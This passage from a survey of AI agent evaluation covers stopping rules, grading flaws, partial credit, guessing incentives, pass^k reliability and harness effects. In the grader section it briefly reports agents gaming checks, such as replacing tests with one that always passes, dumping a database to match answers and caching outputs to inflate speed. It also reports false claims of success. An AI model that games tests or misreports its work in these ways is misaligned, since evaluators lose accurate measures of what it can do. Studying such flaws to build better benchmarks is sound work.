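The researchers tried two simple rules. One submits the patch the first time the agent's tests pass. The other waits until the tests have passed twice on the same patch. The effect of either rule on the share of solved tasks is

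Δ*Q* = −*r* · *u* · δ,

where *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have changed the patch later, and δ is the average gain from those later changes. In the terms of the revision formula, δ = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*, applied only to the patches that change.

For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule would stop 880 of 1,000 runs (*r* = 0.88). If those runs had continued, the agent would have changed 352 of the patches (*u* = 0.40), and the changes would have fixed 28 more patches than they broke (δ = 0.08). Stopping therefore lowers the score by 2.8 points.

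In mini-SWE-agent, δ was almost the same, at 0.07, but *u* was only 0.10, and the loss over all the runs was 0.3 points. The later changes were about as useful in both harnesses, but SWE-agent's runs contained many more of them. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18 because its later changes broke more patches than they fixed, and stopping raised its score by 0.9 points. For four other models, the rule had almost no effect because the project's tests seldom passed during their runs.

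Only measuring δ requires the hidden tests. Ordinary logs are enough to measure *r* and *u* for a new agent, which shows how often a rule could matter but not whether it would help or hurt.

The most careful test of the twice-passed rule used 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. The rule cut the cost by 23% and lowered the score by 1.0 point. The researchers had decided in advance to call quality preserved only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 2 points. It did not, so the true loss may be larger than they were willing to accept. An earlier analysis of the same runs met this criterion, with a change of 0.0 points, but its scoring left out some edits.

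Stopping at the first pass saved 24% to 31% of the cost and lost up to 3.9 points. A fixed cap did worse than either rule. On Qwen3.6-27B's recorded runs, a silent version of Gao and Peng's limit at the 75th percentile saved 13% to 21% of the cost and lost 8 to 16 points when unfinished work scored zero. With automatic submission it still lost up to 4.3 points, though these figures use the older scoring. A cap ends the run whether or not the code works, while a passing test is at least some evidence that it does.

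The harness affected the savings as well as the losses. Qwen3.6-27B took about 90 steps per run in SWE-agent, which has its own file editor and prompts for a review before submission, and about 50 in mini-SWE-agent. In SWE-agent, it solved 81% of one set of tasks at 2.6 times the cost of mini-SWE-agent, where it solved 75%. The twice-passed rule saved 54% of the cost in SWE-agent. Whether that saving is worth the loss of 2.8 points depends on the value of a solved task, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

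### Teaching an agent to stop

An instruction to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4%. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cut off after the tests had passed twice on the same patch. The training data had 215 examples of stopping and 896 of continuing.

The trained agent stopped without any outside rule. Across six training runs, it cut the cost of new tasks by 30% and lost 1.2 points on average, with score changes ranging from −3.1 to +1.2. Again, the researchers couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

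The control experiments suggest that the agent learned to respond to the test results. Training on the same runs without the stopping examples saved nothing. With stopping examples at random points, the agent gave up and solved only 2.2% of the tasks. In SWE-agent, the trained agent saved 57% but lost 3.2 points, so it also learned the rule's weaknesses.

The researchers tested only open models, with extended reasoning turned off where possible, and only projects whose tests they could run. The best closed models may behave differently. The researchers' rules also match only standard test commands, so they can miss an agent's own checking scripts.

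### Giving up on a run that will fail

With perfect hindsight, stopping Qwen3.6-27B's mini-SWE-agent runs at the ideal moment would have cut their cost by 75%. About half of that saving would have come from abandoning runs that never succeeded. Abandoning these runs saves users money but doesn't improve the score on a pass-or-fail benchmark, because an abandoned run and a long failed run both score zero.

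Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small models to monitor an agent and predict failure from its three most recent actions and their results. The monitor checks the run at step 5 and every three steps after that, and ends it if the predicted chance of failure passes a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that it would wrongly stop at most 5% of successful runs in a separate sample.

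On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor let 99% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs continue, stopped 5% of its failed runs and cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On part of SWE-bench Pro, it cut that cost by 24% but stopped 28% of the successful runs, far above the 5% target. Luna would have solved about 104 of the 213 tasks instead of 144, lowering its score from 68% to 49%.

Good predictions don't guarantee savings either. Claude Opus 5 predicted failures better than any other monitor in the study, but its checks were so expensive that they raised the cost per solved task by a third.

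### Whether agents know how far they have got

An agent can time its submission well only if it has some idea of how complete its work is. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether agents on τ²-bench have this ability by asking them to end every message to the customer with one of four progress labels: still needs information, ready to act, acted but not finished, or task completed. They worked out the correct label from the state of the environment before looking at the agent's.

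Four of the 11 models that did all the telecom tasks usually left the label out. The table shows how often four of the others were right. The researchers accepted either of the first two labels if the agent had not yet changed anything.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
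| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48% |

When models mislabeled the stage partway through the task, they mostly chose an earlier one. The five models that were least accurate at this point labeled the task complete in only 10% to 18% of their errors. Astra, by contrast, was always right partway through but often labeled finished work as unfinished. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were also much less accurate after completion than partway through.

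(The figures for Astra and Sol ignore a formatting problem. Both wrapped labels in a data format that the strict checker rejected, and under the strict rules Astra scored zero at every stage.)

This caution may partly reflect how the models understood the label. Many wrong labels came before the customer had confirmed the problem was gone, or after the agent had passed the case to a human. In CodeActionBench, where the agent only had to say whether a physical task was done, Astra correctly claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts. The telecom result therefore doesn't show that Astra generally fails to notice when it has finished.

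Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 artificial scenarios that let them control what the agent saw. In one experiment, they removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of false completion labels rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was equally unfinished in both versions. Some models may have meant that their own part was finished. Still, a harness that stops on this label would have ended most of those episodes too early.

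A further test compared two stopping rules. In one, agents had to report their progress with a label, and the harness used the label to decide when to stop. In the other, the harness stopped after a message without a tool call. Agents completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks under the label rule. Only 1.6% of the runs with labels ended in a premature claim of completion, while 22.7% ended because the label was missing. The two versions also had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole gap.

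In *Done, But Still Working*, the harness asked Qwen3.6-27B directly whether to submit when its tests first passed. The model said yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although 61% to 72% of the patches it chose to keep working on already passed the hidden tests. A fresh copy of the model that saw only the task, the patch and the test output also asked for more work on 160 of 272 correct patches.

This may be a sensible choice under the stopping formula rather than poor judgement. If extra commands carry no penalty and plenty remain, an agent that is 70% sure of its patch should continue as long as more work is likely to help at all. A model that answers "no" may doubt its patch, or may just have no reason to stop yet. An evaluator could distinguish these cases by asking for the probability that the patch is correct, or by deducting points for each round.

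### Why a final score can't identify the problem

An agent gets credit for a task only if it finds a right answer and then submits it before changing it to a wrong one or running out of rounds:

score = P(the agent has a right answer at some point) × P(it submits a right answer, if it had one).

Two agents can both score 60% for different reasons. One finds a right answer in 90% of tasks but submits it in only two thirds of those cases. The other finds a right answer in 60% of tasks and always submits it. The score doesn't show that the first agent needs better timing while the second needs to get better at the tasks.

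*Done, But Not Sure* tests agents in simulated homes and requires a final report. It shows how much deciding when to commit can affect the score. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each left the home in the required state in 40% of episodes. When a correct report was also required, Doubao scored 37% and InternVL scored 17%, mostly because InternVL kept moving around until it ran out of steps.

The requirement can also reverse a ranking. Qwen3-VL-32B reached the required state less often with extended thinking than without it (31% versus 39%), but scored higher with extended thinking (26% versus 19%).

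Other models reported success too early. Depending on the model, between 65% and 88% of these false reports came when the agent had made no progress at all. When the harness began returning messages that an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its score rose by only 0.9. It waited longer to report but didn't complete many more tasks, so it had mostly been unable to do the tasks it reported too early.

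Grading the intermediate answers in a recorded run also shows when an agent committed too late. Committing too early is harder to measure because the recording ends when the agent submits and doesn't show what it would have done with another round. To find out, the harness would have to reject the submission and let the agent continue. If it rejected only wrong answers, the agent could infer from each rejection that it had made a mistake, so a fair test would have to reject some right answers too.

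## What pass-or-fail grading records and loses

Most graders check the submitted answer, check the final state of the environment, or run hidden tests on the agent's code. All three methods sometimes fail a correct solution or pass an incorrect one.

### Comparing answers

An exact-match grader passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference. Suppose the reference answer to the Olympic medals question is 1105. An agent that finds the right total but submits "1,105" fails. Another agent might add up every row whose country starts with "US". This query is faulty because it would normally include the USSR, but the agent passes because this table lists the Soviet Union as "URS".

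Some graders are looser and accept any response that contains the reference answer. If that answer is 1105, they also accept "the total isn't 1105". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, by printing the entire database.

### Comparing states

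Suppose a customer asks for any morning flight and the agent books the one at nine. If the reference database contains a booking for the eight o'clock flight, the agent fails. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that the reference cover every state that a successful agent could reach.

State graders can also go out of date. In the web browser section of OSWorld, the graders checked for specific elements on live websites. The sites later changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks and lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points.

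τ-bench has the opposite problem. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing at all also leaves the database unchanged. It therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

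The do-nothing agent is a useful check on any benchmark because it shows how many points are available for no work. Zhu and colleagues include comparisons with simple baselines in a checklist for benchmark designers. When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found grading flaws in seven and task flaws in seven. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows the checklist by having a separate agent compute each score on data that the tested agent can't reach.

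### Running hidden tests

Hidden tests can check code that looks nothing like the reference solution, but they depend on how their author understood the task. In 2024, OpenAI had people review a sample of SWE-bench tasks, and the reviewers flagged 61.1% of them because the tests might reject valid solutions (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026, *Multi-step SWE*). That review led to SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of the benchmark.

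*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a failed test reflects the agent's mistake or the test's design. Coding agents in the study received a file of house rules, including one about idempotency keys, codes that stop a repeated request from being carried out twice. Codex CLI applied the rule to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned. Its code passed the tests it had written but failed the hidden tests, because those never sent such a key. Adding the file lowered Codex CLI's pass rate by 31 points. The other three agents lost less than 2.5 points on the same tests, so the reading of the task behind those tests was at least a natural one.

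Wrong code can pass when the tests cover too little. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and the benchmark compares the programs' output with a reference on random inputs. The inputs varied in their numbers but not in their shape or memory layout. According to Zhu and colleagues, this limited testing overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

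An agent may also attack the grader. Zhu and colleagues found that in SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without solving any task by replacing the tests with one that always passes. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders while building their benchmark. One submission sped up an encryption function 194-fold by storing outputs for repeated inputs, compared with 38-fold for a legitimate reference solution. They now change the inputs on every timed call.

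Even accurate tests cover only part of what a user wants. METR (2025) checked agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often did what it should but wasn't usable as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

### How grader errors change a score

Let *s* be the share of tasks that the agent really solves, α the share of right solutions that the grader fails, and β the share of wrong ones that it passes. Then

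measured score = *s*(1 − α) + (1 − *s*)β.

If a grader fails 10% of correct solutions (α) and passes 5% of wrong ones (β), an agent that solves 90% of the tasks has an expected score of 81.5%, and even a perfect agent's is only 90%. An agent that solves 10% has an expected score of 13.5%, and a third of its passes are wrong. False passes therefore matter most on hard benchmarks, where agents produce more wrong solutions. Grading errors also multiply the gap between two agents by 1 − α − β, here reducing it from 80 points to 68, if the error rates are the same for both. The rates differ when one agent exploits a loophole and the other doesn't.

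Grading errors accumulate when a task has several separately graded steps. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of correct steps, an agent that gets all eight steps of a task right passes only 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

Sometimes the grader returns no result. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) counts grading errors and tasks that never ran as zeros, so GPT-6 Astra, which leads with a score of 48%, may not have failed all of the other 52%. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, instead leaves out an attempt if repeated grading gives no valid result.

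### Passing every requirement

Even an accurate pass-or-fail grade discards information, because an agent that missed one requirement gets the same grade as an agent that missed all of them. If a task has *n* independent requirements and the agent meets each with probability *q*, it passes with probability *q*^*n*.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Passes a task with 5 requirements | Passes a task with 20 requirements |
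|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Requirements in real tasks are rarely independent. An agent that meets each of five requirements 90% of the time could pass anywhere from 50% to 90% of tasks, depending on how its failures overlap. It passes 50% if it never misses two requirements in the same task, and 90% if it always misses all five together.

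*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) reports both kinds of score for 101 programming assignments in a simulated company. The agent starts with a short handover note and must collect the requirements from documents and 26 simulated colleagues. The harness then runs hidden tests, including "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the old code and should pass on the new code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, gives the results for individual models.

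Multi-step SWE has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large programming requests. Each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous step, and the agent solves a task only if it passes every step.

| Benchmark and model | Partial measure | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% of tests | 6.9% |
| SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% of tests | 7.9% |
| SWE-CoWork, Seed Evolving | 39.1% of tests | 1.0% |
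| Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% of steps | 18.5% |
| Multi-step SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% of steps | 17.8% |
| Multi-step SWE, GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% of steps | 6.9% |

Stripe Evals shows a similar gap for payment software. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*).

In Multi-step SWE, the steps an agent passes tend to cluster in the same tasks. If Claude Opus 5.5 passed each step independently 56.8% of the time, it would solve a typical eight-step task 1% of the time, far below its actual rate of 18.5%. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Clustering also explains how Fable 5.1 can trail Opus 5.5 by 8 points on steps but by less than one point on whole tasks. Fable's passed steps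 are more clustered, especially in tasks about making code faster, of which it solved 45.8% and Opus solved 34.7%.

SWE-CoWork also tested giving the agent all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra's share of passed tests rose by about 16 points, to almost 79%, but it still completed exactly 8 assignments. If requirements passed or failed independently, passing 63% of tests and 8% of assignments would correspond to about five and a half requirements per assignment, and raising 63% to 79% should have raised completion to about 27%. The extra passes must have come mostly in assignments where something else still failed. An all-or-nothing score can't exceed the pass rate of the hardest requirement, even if the agent improves on the others.

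From the completion rate alone, a reader would conclude that missing information didn't matter. The test results alone might make the agent look almost two thirds of the way to replacing a programmer. The completion rate also doesn't show where the work went wrong. Opus 5.5 obtained only 64% of the requirements that its colleagues held, but 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement involved one that the agent knew about and hadn't implemented properly.

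A pass-or-fail grade of the final state also doesn't record how the agent got there. GPT-6 Astra's score of 51.1% in BOBA-Bench reflects only the final code. Cuadron and Gupta also report results under a strict rule, which fails a chain if the agent missed a request or broke a working feature at any point, even if it fixed the problem later. GPT-6 Astra scored 36.1% under that rule.

Pass-or-fail grading also doesn't record how many tokens a successful run used. When *AgentPerturb* tampered with the information given to Hunyuan-3-High, the model's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, mainly because a few became very long.

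### Gradual progress that looks sudden

The table of requirements also shows how steady progress can look like a jump. When an agent's success rate on each of 20 requirements rises from 50% to 70%, its score stays practically zero, but a rise from 90% to 99% increases the score from 12% to 82%.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had often created the jump by their choice of metric. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, it gets an *L*-digit answer exactly right with probability of about *p*^*L*. A smooth rise in *p* then produces a steep rise in exact answers. (The digits aren't really independent, so this is an approximation.)

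They checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how far each was from the right answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact match or a similar all-or-nothing grade for multiple-choice questions.

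Later researchers accepted part of this argument. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models from different random starting points and scored them with a continuous measure of error. The results still fell into two clusters, so a pass mark couldn't explain the whole jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study in which some abilities appeared once a model's training error fell below a threshold, whatever the metric. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

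A sudden rise in a pass-or-fail score is therefore weak evidence that the model itself changed suddenly. Users can still experience a sudden change, because a sum with one wrong digit may be useless to them.

### Why guessing pays

Pass-or-fail grading also rewards an agent for guessing when it is unsure. A right answer normally scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. An agent with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* if it answers and 0 if it declines, so answering maximizes its expected score whenever *p* is above zero.

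Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pass-or-fail grading is one reason models confidently state falsehoods, since both training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that such errors aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). To make an agent answer only when it is more than *t* sure, the designer sets

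*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A confidence threshold of 50% for submitting requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a threshold of 75% requires 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. An agent that is 70% sure of its answer and has no rounds left should submit if there is no penalty. With a penalty of 3 points it should decline, because submitting scores 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points on average and declining scores 0.

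Kalai and colleagues returned to the problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), which proposes "open rubric" evaluations. In these, the model is told the penalty for errors, so testers can check whether it declines to answer more often when the penalty is higher. They suggest adapting existing benchmarks this way because specialised hallucination tests rarely reach the leaderboards.

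The penalty matters especially when a harness demands an answer at the round limit. In the forecasting tests by Ye and colleagues, random guesses at the limit could have added about 7 points to the score. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the same guesses would lower the score by about 14 points. With a penalty of a third of a point, they would make no difference on average. But the harness has to accept "I don't know" as a final answer, or agents just lose points for running out of rounds.

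Penalizing wrong answers makes the score also depend on how well the agent judges its own chances, and agents often judge their work badly. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers lets readers apply a penalty of their choice. Grading must also distinguish declining a task from doing nothing, which τ-bench failed to do on its impossible tasks.

### What partial credit adds

Partial credit keeps some of the information that pass-or-fail grading loses. It can distinguish agents that would otherwise all score near zero, and it shows improvements such as the 16 points in SWE-CoWork. It also reduces the effect of a single faulty test, which can fail an entire task under pass-or-fail grading.

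But partial credit requires weights, and these are often set by accident. Suppose a payment program has 4 tests for charging the card and 16 for formatting the receipt. If the score is the share of tests passed, an agent that formats receipts perfectly but never charges the card scores 80%, four times as much as one that only charges the card correctly. The designer may not have intended this weighting, which comes from the number of tests written for each part.

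Partial credit can also reward work that is useless to the user. In *Take It From Here* (2026), agents take over an unfinished software project and have to deliver a specific change. In one setting they made 219 submissions, of which 184 built correctly and broke no existing features but failed the test for the change. If those three checks had equal weight, each of the 184 would earn two thirds of the marks, probably the same as a project submitted unchanged.

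Partial credit for individual checks is also easier to game. One Multi-step SWE task asks for a program that lays out web pages. Most elements have the same display setting, so a program that always printed that setting would get many individual values right without doing any layout. The grader therefore scores each element all-or-nothing, giving credit only when all its values are correct.

*sudo L7* grades whole tasks as pass or fail. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion the designers marked as essential, but lesser faults don't block it. An otherwise strong attempt can therefore fail because of one confident claim that the work doesn't support. The benchmark also calculates a partial-credit score, weighted by the severity of each fault, but its leaderboard shows only the pass rate.

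## Repeated runs and the measurement of reliability

The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even with the same setup. A benchmark score from a single run gives the average success rate but doesn't show whether the agent would solve the same tasks again.

Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others, while a second agent solves every task with probability 0.6. Both should score about 60% in a single run. Three measures help tell them apart. For a given task, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Evaluators average each measure over the tasks.

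| Invented agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task with probability 0.6 | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |

For the second agent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% and pass^3 is 0.6³ = 21.6%. The two agents are the extremes for a pass@1 of 60%. Any other agent with that average has a pass^3 between 21.6% and 60%, so cubing the average success rate gives only the lowest possible value.

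### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator can estimate both measures by running each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counting the successes, *c*. For each task,

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The first formula subtracts the share of groups that contain only failures. The second gives the share that contain only successes.

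If three of five runs succeed, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in three of those pairs, so pass^2 is 30%, and at least one run succeeds in nine, so pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the success rate of 3/5 would give 36% for pass^2, which is too high on average because it also pairs each run with itself.

Researchers used pass@k first, for code generation, where tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, in which an agent should handle the same request correctly every time. GPT-4o solved about 61% of their retail tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o therefore solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. (A language model played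 the customer and worded the request differently in each run, so part of the variation came from the customer.)

Both measures are still in use. *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports results for one attempt and for four, counting a task as solved if any of the four patches works. *BABA-Bench* reports pass^3 for its 47 patient advocacy tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Tasks passed in all three runs |
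|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 38.3% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 27.7% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.1% | 36.2% | 17 |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Terra by 6 points on pass@1 but trails it by 8 on pass^3. The pass^3 gap is only four tasks and could easily be due to chance.

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* reports a pass^3 of 74.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 68.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Claw-Eval, a tool-use benchmark. The paper gives an average score with partial credit instead of pass@1, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between the models comes from consistency.

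### Sampling error and what reruns can't fix

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks an agent might face. If the agent's true success rate is *p* and the benchmark has *N* tasks, the standard error of a score from one run is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

With *p* = 0.6, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points for 50 tasks and 2.2 for 500. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, or roughly ±14 points for 50 tasks and ±4 for 500.

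Running the same tasks again reduces only part of this error. Let *V* be the variance of the agent's success probability from task to task, and let *W* be the average variance between runs of the same task. With *R* runs of each task, the standard error becomes

√(*V*/*N* + *W*/(*NR*)), where *V* + *W* = *p*(1 − *p*).

More runs reduce only the second term. For the hypothetical agent that always solves the same tasks, *W* is zero, so its standard error on 50 tasks stays at 6.9 points however many times the evaluator runs them. For the agent that solves every task with probability 0.6, *V* is zero, so ten runs of 50 tasks give the same standard error as one run of 500.

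BABA-Bench's confidence intervals show the same effect in real agents. With three runs of 47 tasks and a score of 52.5%, the 95% interval would be about 16 points wide if reruns were as informative as new tasks, and about 29 points wide if they added no information. The published interval is 21 points wide for Claude Opus 5 and 26 for Grok 4.6. Grok's results were more consistent across runs, so its reruns added less information.

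The first term matters when the evaluator wants to predict performance on new tasks. A company that only needs an agent for 50 known tasks can ignore it and make its estimate as precise as it wants by paying for more reruns.

### How much scores change between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per setup. They tested each model at its recommended temperature and at zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across setups.

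Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. The model should then always pick the most likely word, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word that is. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) found a similar problem with arithmetic questions. At temperature zero, repeating an identical run changed whether gpt-oss-20b answered correctly on 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for Mistral Large 3.

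The table shows two of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups.

| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If every task had been equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. Its actual pass@5 was well below 88%, and its actual pass^5 was well above 0.5%. The standard deviation of its scores between runs was 1.5 points, while the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run of 500 tasks. Since variances add, reruns could remove only about half of the variance in its score.

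A small improvement can take many runs to detect. For a real improvement of Δ points and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the usual calculation gives

runs per agent ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. With the typical σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, σ² would be ten times as large, so detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 90 runs.

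A stable average can also hide unstable results on individual tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of GLM-5.1 gave an overall quality score of about 67 out of 100, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Yet of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and got mixed results on the other 16. Its pass^5 was therefore 47% and its pass@5 97%. On one expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

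Scoring only one run per question can also change how models rank. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using tools to search a set of short articles. When one run per question was picked at random, the models' ranking differed from the ranking in the full results 29.3% of the time. The top two models were only 1.9 points apart and the bottom two 1.5, so most of these differences probably involved models that were nearly equal.

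### Does a new harness change more than a rerun?

A developer who changes the harness and gains three points needs to know whether rerunning the old harness would have produced the same gain. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), Liu and Han at Shandong University made this comparison by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, and repeating some runs without changing anything.

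On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%.

Equal percentages don't prove that the harness has no effect on the score. If a harness changes the result on six tasks, the score stays the same when the agent gains three and loses three, but rises by 13 points when it gains all six. Liu and Han therefore also checked whether harnesses kept winning the same tasks. For two models, they counted the tasks on which a pair of harnesses disagreed in both of two runs. The same harness won both times on five tasks, and the winner changed on seven, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

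On a larger set of 445 tasks, most differences between harnesses were small. The main exception was OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 70.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each message. When the model reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those failed. OpenCode solved more tasks with a higher limit, although the gain could have been due to chance.

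With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs on the 45 hardest tasks, so it isn't worse in general. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with that model.

The harness's effect on cost also depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and the extra spending brought no detectable gain in solved tasks.

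Part of the difference comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends with every step. These take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a simpler harness doesn't always use fewer tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code because it took 141 steps per attempt instead of 104.

Two other studies found a similar pattern. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that a bare-bones harness was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex on 100 tasks, while costs differed widely. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Berkeley study, HarnessTax, in which the choice of harness changed pass rates by only a few points. The article also covers an earlier version of the Shandong study, which had five models and the same median of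 13%.

These results come from working harnesses that allow long runs, so harness rules may still matter in a benchmark with three rounds. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A strict format check or a tight round limit could have an equally large effect.

By their calculations, comparing single runs on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. A single run can still be misleading on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but the difference was not significant when both runs were combined.

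### Measuring reliability separately from success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs.
- Robustness covers how well the agent copes with tool errors, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
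- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do.

Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p̂* − 1)²,

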